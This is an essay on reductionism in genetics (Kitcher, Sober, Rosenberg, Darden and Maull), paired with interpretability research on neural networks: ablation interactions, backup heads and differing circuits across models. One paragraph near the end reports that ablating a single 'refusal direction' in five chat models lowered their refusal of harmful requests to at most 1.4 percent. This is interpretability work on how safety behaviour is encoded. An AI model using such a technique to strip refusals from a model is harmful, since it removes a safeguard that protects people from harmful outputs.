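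### Epistasis between the parts of a network

Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, applied Fisher's formula to neural networks. One of their models, DNABERT-2, learned to fill in hidden pieces of DNA sequences, but the interactions they measured are between rows of the network's weights, not between genes. Each row determines what one layer adds to a single number in the residual stream. They set rows to zero and measured the rise in DNABERT-2's loss on human DNA.

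Ablating one row in the ninth layer raised the loss by 0.0218, and ablating another row in the same layer raised it by 0.0064. Ablating both raised it by 2.0400, so the epistasis was

2.0400 − 0.0218 − 0.0064 = 2.0118.

A researcher who tested the rows one at a time would have dismissed both. The four losses follow almost the same pattern as the sweet peas, because serious damage appears only when both rows are missing. If an experimenter ablated each row independently half the time, an additive model would still explain about 67 percent of the variance in the loss.

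The researchers also measured the effects of many combinations drawn from ten rows, including these two. They fitted several models to some of the combinations and tested them on 20 others. They scored the models by R², the share of variance a model explains, which is negative if the model does worse than always predicting the average.

| Model | R² with rows at half strength | R² with rows set to zero |
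|---|---|---|
| Additive, with fitted effects | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Additive plus all 45 pairs | 0.89 | 0.79 |

Summing the effects of single ablations did far worse, with an R² of −0.02 at half strength. The fitted additive model does better because it gives each row its average effect across many combinations, similar to the averaged effects in the protein dispute. The pairwise model had the smaller average error in all 100 alternative splits of the combinations, and the same two rows always had the largest interaction in the main analysis, at both strengths. The exact R² values are less certain because they are based on 20 test combinations.

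In the language model SmolLM2-1.7B, the interaction was in the opposite direction. Ablating one row raised the loss by 287 percent, but ablating a second row raised it by only 2 percent, whether or not the first was also ablated. Removing the second row therefore canceled nearly all the damage from removing the first, which is masking in Bateson's sense. Because this looked like a programming error, Tzanakakis and colleagues repeated the measurements with independently written code, and got the same values. They do not know the mechanism, and they present both cases as examples of what can happen in a particular model, not as evidence of how often it happens.

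Yavuz's 12 neurons show that ablation effects can also add up almost exactly. A researcher can't tell whether effects add up without testing combinations. Testing every pair is feasible for ten rows, but the layer in SmolLM2 has 2,048 rows and therefore about 2.1 million pairs, not counting larger groups.

### Backup components

Such interactions can arise from self-repair, in which later components compensate for ablated ones, as Hu and colleagues describe. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 small, an early language model. When the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", certain attention heads copy the name "Mary" to the output. After the researchers ablated these heads, other heads that had contributed little before did much of the copying.

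Suppose a head adds 3 to the correct answer's logit, and a later backup head adds nothing while the first is working but adds 2 when the first is ablated. Ablating the first head lowers the logit by only 1, ablating the backup doesn't change it, and ablating both lowers it by 3. The epistasis is 3 − 1 − 0 = 2. Single ablations would make the first head look a third as important as it is and the backup look useless.

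Organisms compensate for damage too. According to *Synthetic rescue in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, cells already have several partly overlapping ways to repair DNA, and may tolerate a defect in one while the others still work. In genetic compensation, the organism instead changes how much it uses other genes. Andrea Rossi and colleagues reported a case in zebrafish in 2015. Temporarily reducing the product of the gene *egfl7* caused severe defects in the blood vessels, but most fish with a damaging mutation in the gene had no obvious defect, and these fish made more of some related proteins.

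A network's weights stay fixed during an ablation experiment, so a backup head can respond only to a change in its input, and it does so within a single run. Retraining a damaged network is closer to what the zebrafish did. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), Meyes, Lu and colleagues removed up to 80 percent of the filters (groups of weights that detect a pattern) in one layer of an image-recognition network, and one round of retraining restored most of the lost accuracy. They also found that ablating two units together in a small network for reading handwritten digits did more harm than the two separate ablations combined, which they attribute to redundancy.

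Researchers cannot tell from epistasis alone whether a component responded to the damage or already performed the same function. The two rows in DNABERT-2 could be redundant for either reason. In a network, unlike in a fish, a researcher can check this directly by ablating one component while holding the other at its earlier activation. If this causes more damage than ablating the first component and letting the second change, the second had been compensating.

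## Whether chromosomes explain Mendel's laws better than molecules do

The objections so far mostly concern whether anyone could derive Mendel's laws from molecular biology. In his third argument, Kitcher supposes that someone has derived the corrected law of independent assortment from chemistry. He argues that the derivation wouldn't explain why the law holds, and that the behavior of chromosomes already does.

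### Pairing and separation

On the chromosomal explanation, genes on different chromosome pairs assort independently because the pairs separate independently in meiosis. This happens because each pair lines up on the spindle independently of the others, so the chromosomes from the father, for example, have no tendency to face the same way. The answers start to involve chemistry at around the next step, when one asks how the spindle forms or why chromosomes become more compact beforehand.

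Each answer explains the fact before it, but Kitcher thinks that combining them into one long derivation, from chemistry up to the law, would not give the best explanation, because a detail that helps explain one step may be irrelevant to the next. Anyone who knows that the pairs separate independently can see why the law holds without knowing what chromosomes are made of, and the chemical details would only make the reason harder to see.

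He supports this by treating meiosis as one of a general kind of process, which he calls PS-processes (for pairing and separation). Kitcher's 1999 paper describes them in most detail. In a PS-process, things come in pairs whose members have corresponding parts. The pairs enter an arena, where partners can exchange corresponding parts, and then exactly one member of each pair goes into a "winner's box". In meiosis the things are chromosomes and the winner's box is an egg or a sperm, but the outcome would be the same whatever genes were made of.

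Kitcher argues that pair-separation processes (PS-processes) have nothing in common at the level of molecules. Direct bonds or many helper molecules might hold the two partners together, and electromagnetic forces or gravity might pull them apart. This is an example of multiple realization, in which different lower-level arrangements produce the same higher-level kind. Someone using only molecular terms could describe each case but could not pick out the kind.

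### Why a better mind would not help

A reductionist might answer that the molecular derivation seems unhelpful only because people get lost in it, and that a more powerful mind would see the explanation in the chemistry. Kitcher replies that the derivation cannot show, even to someone who follows all of it, that genes assort as they do because meiosis is a PS-process and any PS-process would have similar results. He therefore concludes that the failure is objective, which Rosenberg later disputed.

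The 1999 paper illustrates the point with a puzzle about births. In 1710 the physician John Arbuthnot pointed out that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of the previous 82 years. If either sex had been equally likely to be the majority in any year, the chance of boys leading every time was (1/2)⁸², and Arbuthnot credited divine providence. An imaginary "Mad Mechanist" instead traces the molecules involved in every conception, works out which sperm fertilized the egg, and adds up the boys and girls for each year.

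The biologist's explanation is much shorter. When one sex is rarer among adults, parents who tend to produce that sex have more grandchildren on average, so natural selection pushes the adult ratio toward one to one. More boys than girls die before adulthood, so more boys have to be born to reach that ratio. This explains why boys outnumbered girls at birth in all 82 years, which the Mad Mechanist's totals do not, and it would still hold if different sperm had fertilized the eggs.

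The example is persuasive, but it fits meiosis imperfectly. Natural selection explains the ratio, but pairing and separation alone do not guarantee independent assortment. Suppose an organism has *A* and *a* on one chromosome pair and *B* and *b* on another, and the pairs always separate so that *A* ends up with *B*. Every germ cell still gets exactly one member of each pair, which is all the definition of a PS-process requires. Yet half the germ cells are *AB*, half are *ab*, and none are *Ab* or *aB*.

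Deriving the law of independent assortment also requires the premise that the pairs separate independently. Kitcher adds this premise in his 1984 argument when he mentions that chromosomes have no preferred orientation on the spindle. But biologists had to discover that fact about real spindles by studying cells. The general kind, pair-separation processes, therefore explains less of the law than Kitcher's argument needs.

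### Meiosis varies less than dominance does

Waters disputed the specifics of the argument in 1990. One weak point is that biologists face less variety than the argument assumes. A PS-process could in principle work by gravity, but meiosis uses similar molecules in very different organisms. Yeast, peas and people all build the spindle from the protein tubulin and hold their chromosomes together with related proteins. A molecular account of meiosis could therefore cover most of the organisms that Mendel's laws cover. It would leave out hypothetical PS-processes, but classical geneticists were not trying to explain those.

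Kitcher sees part of this problem. He rejects the easy argument that pairing and separation could happen in a world without molecules, because a reductionist could restrict the kind to cases that involve molecules. His own argument works only if those cases also lack a common molecular description. But by the same reasoning, a reductionist could restrict the kind further, to meiosis in living things, where the molecules have a lot in common.

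Dominance has different mechanisms in different cases, and the molecular details improve the explanation of it. An overactive oncogene and a broken allele that leaves the cell with too little protein can look equally dominant in a breeding experiment, but an extra normal copy of the gene should correct only the protein shortage. So multiple realization alone is not a reason to prefer the higher-level explanation.

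### General explanations and deep ones

Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, gave a more general reply. He had used multiple realization against reductionism in 1984, as Kitcher did, but came to think that the argument depends on valuing only one of two virtues an explanation can have.

The standard example comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch on each side passes through a square hole one inch wide, but not through a round hole one inch across. Putnam held that the shapes explain this, and that a description of the peg's molecules would be a terrible explanation or none at all. Sober contrasts that description with the suggestion that the peg fits through the square hole because it is green. The color is irrelevant because it has no part in causing the outcome. The molecular account gives more detail than most people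 would want, but it still explains why the peg fits through one hole and not the other.

Lower-level details can also change the prediction. Let P be a higher-level property with two possible realizations, A₁ and A₂, and let Q be the effect. If each realization gives Q its own probability, then

Pr(Q | P) = Pr(Q | A₁) × Pr(A₁ | P) + Pr(Q | A₂) × Pr(A₂ | P).

Sober's example is smoking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 percent of smokers inhale an ingredient that gives them a 20 percent chance of lung cancer, and the other 30 percent inhale one that gives them a 5 percent chance. Smoking then carries a risk of 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 5 = 15.5 percent. That figure is correct for smokers as a group, but if we know which ingredient a particular smoker inhales, that person's risk is either 20 or 5 percent. The group figure would also change if cigarette makers changed the share of smokers who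 inhale each ingredient.

Sober concludes that higher-level explanations are often more general and lower-level ones often deeper, and that no objective rule ranks generality above depth. Unifying different phenomena is a reason to *believe* a theory, but once we believe both explanations, Sober regards the choice between them as a matter of taste.

The choice between a chromosomal and a molecular explanation often depends on the question, so it is more than a matter of taste. To explain why independent assortment holds in peas, flies and people, we need to know what they have in common, but to explain why one of Mendel's laws fails in a particular mouse, we need to know what is different about that mouse.

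### The mouse that breaks the law of segregation

In meiotic drive, one member of a chromosome pair is more likely than the other to be passed on. The mouse *t*-allele that Kitcher discusses is a well-known example. Males with one copy pass it to 95 percent of their sperm.

This violates the law of segregation, which predicts 50 percent, but it need not violate independent assortment. If such a male also carries *B* and *b* on another chromosome pair, and the two pairs do not influence each other, then 47.5 percent of his sperm carry *t* with *B*, 47.5 percent carry *t* with *b*, 2.5 percent carry the normal allele with *B*, and 2.5 percent carry the normal allele with *b*.

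The male's chromosomes pair and separate, and each sperm gets one member of each pair. This mouse fits the definition of a PS-process like any other, so the definition cannot explain why the figure is 95 percent and not 50. An explanation has to include something that the *t*-allele does and the normal allele doesn't. It need not be molecular at first. A biologist with a microscope might find, for instance, that sperm with the normal allele swim badly. But the next question would be how an allele could have that effect, which is a question about what the allele makes.

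Sober's formula shows how meiotic drive affects the general law. Suppose 2 percent of the males with two different alleles at this locus carry *t*, and the rest pass on their two alleles equally often. The average chance that a male passes on a given allele, taking that allele to be *t* in carriers, is 0.98 × 50 + 0.02 × 95 = 50.9 percent. This is close to Mendel's 50 percent but far below the carriers' 95 percent, and it would rise if *t* spread.

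The 1999 paper allows for such cases. It describes a "Not-So-Mad Mechanist", who accepts the general explanation of the sex ratio and then asks what makes sperm that produce boys more likely to fertilize an egg. It also grants that the pairing of chromosomes in meiosis raises important molecular questions. The third argument is left with the plausible claim that chromosomes better explain why the law holds so widely. That claim does not show that molecular biology fails to explain the law, let alone that biologists can do without it when the law does not hold.

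### Networks that behave alike and compute differently

Multiple realization is easy to produce in neural networks by training the same design many times from different random starting weights. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to determine whether the number of 1s so far in a sequence was odd or even. Each network read the sequence one symbol at a time and carried the activations of six hidden units from each step to the next. All 30 reached 100 percent accuracy.

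To find out where a network kept its running answer, the researchers ran it on two different beginnings. They then patched some of the hidden units' activations from one run into the other and checked whether the output followed the beginning those activations came from. The smallest set of units that passed this test more than 90 percent of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

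They ran a similar test on GPT-2 small and on five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random seed. The models had to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John that revealed GPT-2's backup heads, where the right answer is the name that has appeared only once. They replaced the activations of a few attention heads with those from a sentence in which Mary was the repeated name, and checked whether the model now gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary". They tried every combination of each model's 14 most influential heads.

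| Model | Success of best pair of heads | Success of best three heads | Heads needed to pass 90% | Heads needed to pass 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

All six models complete at least 98.9 percent of the sentences correctly, so accuracy doesn't reveal these differences. But the number of heads is a poor measure of how different the mechanisms are. All five seeds need two heads at a cutoff of 90 percent, but two of them need three at 95 percent. He and colleagues stress that a circuit's size can jump in this way. In one model, the number of heads needed at the higher cutoff went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed high.

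Sampling error can also create false differences. The researchers imitated the usual practice of scoring every candidate circuit on 100 prompts, in cases where the best candidate fell half a percentage point short of the cutoff. They wrongly concluded 38 percent of the time that a small enough circuit existed. With 2,000 prompts, they were still wrong 16 percent of the time.

Some of the differences hold up under stricter testing. He and colleagues also audited larger models, with tests designed to limit the chance of a false claim to 5 percent. Three Qwen2.5 models recall the capitals of countries almost perfectly, but the model with 1.5 billion parameters needs exactly two heads to carry the answer, while the models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion each need exactly three.

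### What would make two mechanisms the same

None of these experiments shows whether the models use different algorithms. Two heads in one model might perform the same function as three in another, just as different numbers of helper molecules might hold two chromosomes together.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which circuits in two models can correspond: they perform the same function, emerge at a similar point in training, sit in similar positions, connect to other components in similar ways, or correspond to similar geometric structures in the weights or activations. An attention head's number within its layer is arbitrary, because the heads in a layer are architecturally interchangeable. Trott tracked heads that attend to the previous token in four small Pythia models, each trained with nine random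 seeds. The heads nearly always emerged after about 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied more.

The five GPT-2 seeds look more alike when seen this way. The heads in the best pair have different numbers in each model, but one is always from layer 8 and the other from layer 9 or 10. This agreement in position is only suggestive, since heads in the same layer can do different things.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to test whether two models share an algorithm without first identifying it. They make variants of each model by altering components that do not matter for the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a model's internal representations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. If this is true of neither model, the score is 1 and the two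 models count as equivalent.

One test of the method used models with handwritten algorithms. Each model decided whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list first, and two counted instead. Each algorithm had 100 variants. Pairs of models that shared an algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting model averaged 0.01.

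On sentences like the one about Mary and John, GPT-2 models scored 0.73 on average when compared with each other, Pythia models scored 0.92, and comparisons across the two families averaged 0.13. Earlier circuit studies had found the same division. If the method is reliable, a researcher could study Pythia-160M and apply the result to Pythia-2.8B. However, models in the same family also share training data and much of their design, which could make their representations similar even if their algorithms differ. The handwritten models are better evidence, but they are far simpler than a trained language model.

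### Many circuits in one model

Different circuits can also implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C, and has to answer D. They varied how common the words were and used an automated search to find the circuit responsible. Three searches per model on each of four word-frequency ranges and one mixed set produced 75 circuits.

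In the largest model, circuits for different ranges of word frequency shared on average 37 percent of their combined connections, and circuits from two searches on the same range shared 38 percent, so the low overlap between ranges doesn't show that the circuits were specialized. When connections found for just one range were added to those common to all five conditions, they raised accuracy on the other ranges by 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

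Such a result could mean that the tests are too weak to find real differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small models on a task with two rules, where the first token told the model whether to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components. The same search found circuits that shared 21 percent of their connections across rules and 79 percent within a rule, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

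Finding several circuits in one network is different from multiple realization. Two mice, or two networks with different weights, are two realizations. The 15 circuits from one Pythia model are simplified descriptions of a single set of weights, and they differ partly because the search has to choose which of several dispensable connections to keep. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that the model may also contain several independent pathways, but their evidence does not establish this. The many valid circuits in toy networks raise the same problem. A researcher has to rule out that the search produced the differences before asking whether a higher-level account covers different mechanisms.

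### When a higher-level account survives

Sober's formula suggests a test for whether a higher-level account can ignore differences between realizations. It can if every realization gives an effect the same probability, because knowing which one is present then adds nothing to the prediction. If the probabilities differ, the account gives an average that depends on how common each realization is.

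An account can pass this test for one effect and fail it for another. The claim that the network tracks whether the number of 1s is odd correctly predicts the answers of all 30 recurrent networks. The claim that two hidden units carry the running answer holds for ten of them. In the other 20, swapping the activations of a pair of units never makes the output follow the swap more than 90 percent of the time, whichever pair is chosen. Anyone who wants to intervene on a network needs to know which units carry the running answer, and has to find this out for each network separately.

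Some accounts of internal mechanisms do hold across models. He and colleagues tested the claim that refusal depends on a single direction in activation space, using the five chat models that most often refused harmful requests. Removing that direction reduced the models' refusal rates on 572 harmful requests from between 65 and 91 percent to at most 1.4 percent. Adding such a direction made them refuse at least 94.5 percent of harmless requests. Each model has its own direction, but one description of what it does fits all five. Like the claim that chromosome pairs separate independently, this description is general because it leaves out what the mechanism is made of, and it does not explain how a model recognizes a harmful request.

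The range of conditions also matters. The recurrent networks read sequences of only six symbols. If some of them failed on longer sequences, "tracks whether the number is odd" would no longer be true of those networks, and a researcher could not tell from that account which ones failed or why. The researcher would have to compare the networks' hidden units, as a biologist has to compare the *t*-allele with the normal one.

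## Rosenberg's defense of molecular explanation

Alexander Rosenberg never accepted Kitcher's view that molecular explanations have a more basic problem than human limits. In 1985 and 1994 he considered them the best explanations in principle but too complex for people to use. By 2006 he held that biology needs them and that better computers had made them feasible.

### Biology as an instrument

*Instrumental Biology, or The Disunity of Science* (1994) sets out Rosenberg's earlier view. Dupré (1995) explains in a review of the book that Rosenberg believed everything happens because of the laws that govern physical particles. But natural selection favors structures for what they do, regardless of how they are built, so a biological kind such as "wing" covers too many physical arrangements for anyone to describe. Rosenberg concluded that biological theories are useful instruments rather than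 true descriptions of nature's basic kinds, a position called instrumentalism.

Gasper had already criticized this line of thought in *Reduction and Instrumentalism in Genetics* (1992). Rosenberg had claimed that Kitcher's arguments show that reduction is impossible only because of our intellectual limits, and that this kind of antireductionism supports instrumentalism. Gasper rejected both claims, but also held that Kitcher had misdiagnosed the main reason reduction fails.

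The step to instrumentalism looks weak, because chromosome pairs can be real even if people need the concept only because the molecular description is too long. The claim about intellectual limits matters more for Rosenberg's later position. If those limits are the only obstacle, better computers could make reduction possible, but if Gasper is right, computing power alone will not be enough.

### A historical science with one law

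Rosenberg's later position, set out in *Reductionism in a Historical Science* (2001), is that the same fact about selection leaves biology with almost no laws. Suppose a biologist proposes the law that all F are G, where F is a functional kind such as "wing". G could be a structure, but selection does not distinguish between structures with the same function, so wings probably have no interesting structure in common. G could instead be a second function, but things with different structures have different side effects, so selection is unlikely to have given them all the same second function.

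Exceptions also accumulate because one species' adaptation creates a problem for its competitors and predators. If spots that look like eyes protect butterflies from birds, selection will favor birds that can tell the difference. Generalizations in molecular biology have exceptions too. Biologists thought all enzymes were proteins until they found RNA that splices itself.

Rosenberg agrees with Kitcher that genetics has no laws for molecular biology to derive, but he does not count this against reductionism. He thinks the corrected law of independent assortment describes a historical fact about chromosomes on Earth, and that the question for reductionism is what best explains such facts.

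Kitcher's answer was that chromosomes pair and separate, whatever they are made of. Rosenberg replies that preferring this answer because the molecular one is too long makes people the measure of what counts as an explanation, a view he calls "explanatory Protagoreanism". He adds that the various molecular processes do have something in common, since selection favored each of them for pairing and separating chromosomes. However, this reply describes what the processes share in terms of pairing and separation, the category that Kitcher said chemistry could not supply.

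Rosenberg holds that natural selection is the only real law in biology. *Critical notice* (Weber, 2007), a review of Rosenberg's *Darwinian Reductionism* (2006), gives one of the book's formulations of the law: if x and y are competing organisms and x is fitter than y in their environment, then there is probably some generation in which x has more descendants than y. Rosenberg treats fitness as a propensity, a tendency that bad luck can frustrate. If "fitter" meant "actually leaves more descendants", the law would be trivial.

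Weber doubts that selection is the only law, because not every biological kind depends on what selection favored. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations for the electrical pulses of nerve cells, for example, follow from physical laws together with facts about the cell membrane. They would still hold if the pulses had evolved for different reasons in different species.

### Why butterflies have eyespots

Rosenberg borrows a distinction from the philosopher of history William Dray. A how-possibly explanation removes a reason for thinking that something could not have happened. A why-necessary explanation shows that, given certain facts and perhaps laws, it had to happen.

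Biologists usually explain the eyespots on butterfly wings by their effect on birds. The spots draw attacks to parts of the wing that a butterfly can survive losing, or they resemble an owl's eyes. Rosenberg regards this as a how-possibly explanation. It does not identify the other defenses that were available to the butterfly's ancestors, such as tasting bad, or trace how escaping from birds made eyespots more common. He argues that biologists need to know the genes to do this.

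Rosenberg's example is the buckeye butterfly, which shares many wing-building genes with the fruit fly. In the fly, the gene *distal-less* helps form the tip of the wing. In the buckeye, it is also active at the center of each future eyespot. Killing the cells there prevents the eyespot from developing, and moving them makes one develop in the new place. In 1999 Sean Carroll's team reported that the gene circuit that forms these centers is a modified version of one that insects already used to separate the front and back of the wing.

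The discovery explains how butterflies could evolve eyespots, since their ancestors already had much of the genetic circuit, but it does not show that they had to. A lineage with the same circuit might never have had the right mutations, or might first have evolved a bad taste to deter predators. Rosenberg admits that the explanation is still incomplete. Even a complete one would have to include accidents, such as which mutations happened when, so "why-necessary" is a strong term for it.

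### Selection among molecules

Since all these explanations rely on natural selection, a reductionist has to account for selection too. In 2001 Rosenberg assumed that selection results from ordinary physics and chemistry, and warned that if it were irreducible, all of biology would be too. According to Weber, *Darwinian Reductionism* presents selection among molecules as a physical law that does not follow from any other. The versions for cells and organisms can then be derived from it in principle.

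The argument concerns molecules that help make copies of themselves. Suppose, in an invented example, that molecule X copies itself at a rate of 0.5 per hour and breaks down at 0.1, while molecule Y copies itself at 1.0 and breaks down at 0.7. As long as there are enough building blocks, X multiplies faster, at a net rate of 0.4 against Y's 0.3. In surroundings where Y breaks down at 0.5 instead, its net rate rises to 0.5 and it multiplies faster than X. Rosenberg argues that no derivation from specific chemical conditions covers every such case, because infinitely many combinations of stability, copying and surroundings can make one molecule multiply faster than its competitors.

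Weber points out that this sounds like an argument for antireductionism, because antireductionists also value natural selection for uniting physically different processes. The invented example raises another doubt. Chemistry supplies the rates and arithmetic determines the winner, so an additional law of nature seems unnecessary, and selection can be entirely physical without being such a law.

### From one gradient to a segmented fly

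Rosenberg's main case is the development of the fruit fly. In 1985 he wrote that biologists did not seem close to explaining development in molecular terms. In 1997 he quoted that passage and said it had since become outdated. Edward Lewis, Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus had won the 1995 Nobel Prize in Medicine for work on the genes involved in the fly's development.

The process has roughly four steps:

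1. Before fertilization, the mother's cells supply RNA from the gene *bicoid*, which attaches to the front end of the egg.
2. After fertilization, the egg translates this RNA into a protein that spreads toward the back, so its concentration falls with distance from the front.
3. Different concentrations switch different genes on or off. About 25 segmentation genes respond, first marking out broad regions, then dividing them into segments and giving each segment a front and a back.
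4. Other genes then direct the development of particular body parts.

An idealized calculation shows how a smooth gradient can produce a sharp boundary. Suppose that the concentration at distance x from the front is

c(x) = c₀e^(−x/λ),

where c₀ is the concentration at the front and λ sets how quickly it falls. If a gene is on wherever the concentration exceeds a threshold θ, its boundary lies at x = λ ln(c₀/θ). Doubling the amount of protein should then move the boundary back by λ ln 2. If λ is a fifth of the embryo's length, that is about 14 percent of the length.

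The molecular account also predicts what happens when experimenters switch on a gene in the wrong place. Walter Gehring's team did this with *eyeless*, a gene that starts the development of eyes. The flies grew eyes on their wings, legs and antennae, and cells in these eyes responded to light. The corresponding mouse gene had the same effect in flies.

Rosenberg later supported his claim that genes literally program the embryo with a computer model from Bodnar's *Programming the Drosophila embryo* (1997). According to Weber, the model treats most of the genes as switches that are on or off depending on whether certain proteins exceed a threshold. The model ran on a personal computer, reproduced the patterns of gene activity in living embryos and predicted some interactions between genes.

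### Whether the embryo case is purely molecular

The biologist Lewis Wolpert asked whether one could predict an embryo's development from its full DNA sequence and the location of every protein and RNA molecule in the egg. Rosenberg expected that biologists eventually could, without relying on cellular machinery they had not explained in molecular terms.

The *bicoid* gradient, however, depends on an egg whose front end the mother has already established. Rosenberg replies that biologists can explain the mother's reproductive system too, because it also developed from molecules. But she also came from a structured egg, so each explanation relies on some cellular structure from the generation before, and the series ends only at the origin of life. The fly is also a favorable case for Rosenberg, because its nuclei divide many times inside a single cell, where proteins can spread easily among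 them.

Laubichler and Wagner (2001), in *How molecular is molecular developmental biology?*, defended the antireductionist consensus against Rosenberg with several examples from developmental biology. Frost-Arnold (2004), in *How to be an Anti-Reductionist about Developmental Biology*, replied that their examples would refute only a very strong form of reductionism, and offered a different example, the front-to-back axis of the chick. This axis depends on gravity, which acts on the egg as it turns inside the hen. The explanation must include the position of the whole egg, even though a reductionist can say that gravity acts on the egg's molecules.

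Weber accepts that the fly model is impressive but denies that the embryo runs a program. In Weber's view, a program is a part that a machine's designer or user included to control it, and an embryo has no designer or user. The model shows only that the embryo behaves as if its genes were logical switches. This objection does not challenge the causal account, which is most of what Rosenberg needs.

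### Stripes, spots and tails

Kitcher raises a problem that would remain even with a complete molecular account of the fly. James Murray developed a mathematical model in which two chemicals react and spread through an animal's skin at different rates, leaving a pattern. The pattern depends on a number γ that grows with the area of skin. For a given pair of spreading rates that allows both stripes and spots, stripes form when γ is below a threshold γ* and spots form when it is above.

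An animal with a striped body and a spotted tail would need

γ(body) < γ* ≤ γ(tail),

which is impossible because the body has more skin than the tail. Spotted animals can have striped tails, but striped animals cannot have spotted ones. The explanation is the same whichever chemicals are involved, so a list of the chemicals in each species would not reveal it.

Rosenberg answers that Murray presented a similar model of butterfly wings as a mechanism that might operate, and called for measurements to find out whether it does. Rosenberg is right about the evidence, and Kitcher agrees that such models need support from molecular biology. But if biologists found the chemicals in leopards, and the chemicals behaved as Murray supposed, the comparison of areas would still explain the tails, and the chemistry would show that this explanation applies.

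### What computing power adds

Computers can store molecular accounts that are too long for people to remember, which answers the complaint about length. Rosenberg also remarks that scientists have repeatedly overcome supposed limits on what we can know. How much computers help depends on the task. If each of the 25 segmentation genes is either on or off, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, combinations, which an ordinary computer can list. Gehring estimated that about 2,500 genes take part in building a fly's eye, and the number of combinations for that many genes, 2²⁵⁰⁰, has 753 digits. Doubling a computer's speed would let it cover only one more gene in the same time.

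Rosenberg raised this worry himself and answered that the actual rules may be much simpler, which is an empirical question. Also, simulating one embryo means following only one path through these combinations. Biologists might therefore be able to predict how an embryo will develop long before they can say which differences in its genes would matter.

*Understanding Pattern Formation in Embryos* (2020) notes that simulations of development now exist, as Wolpert predicted, but asks whether they are enough to explain it. Work on the fly suggests that they are not enough by themselves. In *Canalization of Gene Expression and Domain Shifts in the Drosophila Blastoderm*, Manu, Surkova and colleagues (2009) used an accurate model of part of the gene network to study how development reduces variation between embryos. They showed that the reactions have attractors, which are stable states that the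 system approaches from different starting conditions. They needed the model to discover this, but the explanation is a general fact about how the model's possible paths are arranged, which no single run would show.

Researchers can already simulate a trained neural network exactly, which is what Rosenberg hoped for in biology. A complete record of a run meets Dray's standard for a why-necessary explanation, since it shows that the output had to follow. But the record does not show which few multiplications made the answer "Paris" rather than "Rome" and which made no difference. Rosenberg was not writing about networks, but the comparison suggests that showing why something had to happen is not always enough to explain it.

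Computing power is more useful for running altered versions of a network, as He et al. and Yavuz did to test every combination of a dozen or so components. A simulated embryo would be just as easy to mutate. But someone still has to choose which components to test, and that requires some idea of which ones might matter.

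## Linking fields and finding mechanisms without deriving theories

Breeding experiments gave early geneticists evidence of hereditary units but no way to locate those units in the body, so they often relied on another science to learn where to look. In *Interfield Theories*, Darden and Maull (1977) used such cases to develop an alternative to theory reduction. They argued that philosophers such as Nagel had treated whole fields of science as if they were theories.

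Darden and Maull define a field as having a central problem, accepted facts that bear on the problem, expectations about what would solve it, and techniques for finding a solution. It need not have a theory. Geneticists ask how organisms inherit traits and rely on breeding, while cytologists ask what parts cells have and what those parts do, and rely mainly on the microscope. One field can't be derived from another, because only statements can be derived, and fields include techniques and goals. But a theory can explain how the things studied in two fields are related, for instance as part to whole or cause to effect. Darden and Maull call this an interfield theory.

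### Breeding and microscopy

Their first case is the chromosome theory of heredity, which Sutton and Theodor Boveri proposed independently in the early 1900s. At the time, genes were hypothetical and known only by their effects, but biologists could see chromosomes and suspected what their function was. Both came in pairs whose members separated when an organism made germ cells. If genes are in the chromosomes, this similarity is expected, because genes go wherever their chromosomes go.

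The theory also let biologists use each field to correct the other. According to Sutton, cytologists had believed that when an organism made germ cells, the chromosomes from its mother stayed together as a set, and so did those from its father. Every germ cell would then carry only maternal or only paternal alleles, and no two genes would ever assort independently. Mendel had found that some genes in peas do. Sutton therefore predicted that each pair of chromosomes separates independently of the others, and later observations confirmed it. Mendel's second law was thus historically evidence for the same fact about chromosomes that serves as a premise in the law's derivation.

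Predictions also went from cytology to genetics. Organisms have far fewer chromosomes than genes, so Sutton and Boveri expected exceptions to independent assortment. Geneticists soon found these exceptions, which are called linkage. Cytologists had seen places where paired chromosomes intertwine, but had largely ignored them because they knew of no function for them. Morgan connected these places with crossing over, and further work showed that chromosomes exchange parts there.

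Bridges combined the two techniques in one investigation. The locus for white eyes is on the X chromosome. A daughter normally gets one X from each parent, and a son gets his only X from his mother. White-eyed mothers and red-eyed fathers should therefore have red-eyed daughters and white-eyed sons, but a few daughters had white eyes. Bridges inferred that these daughters had received both of their mother's X chromosomes and a Y from their father, and then found flies with two X chromosomes and a Y under the microscope.

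Darden and Maull doubt that anyone would describe this as reducing cytology to genetics, or genetics to cytology. That seems right, although it doesn't rule out reduction in Nagel's sense. Once biologists had confirmed the premises about chromosomes, they could derive the corrected second law from them. Darden and Maull's account better explains how biologists arrived at those premises.

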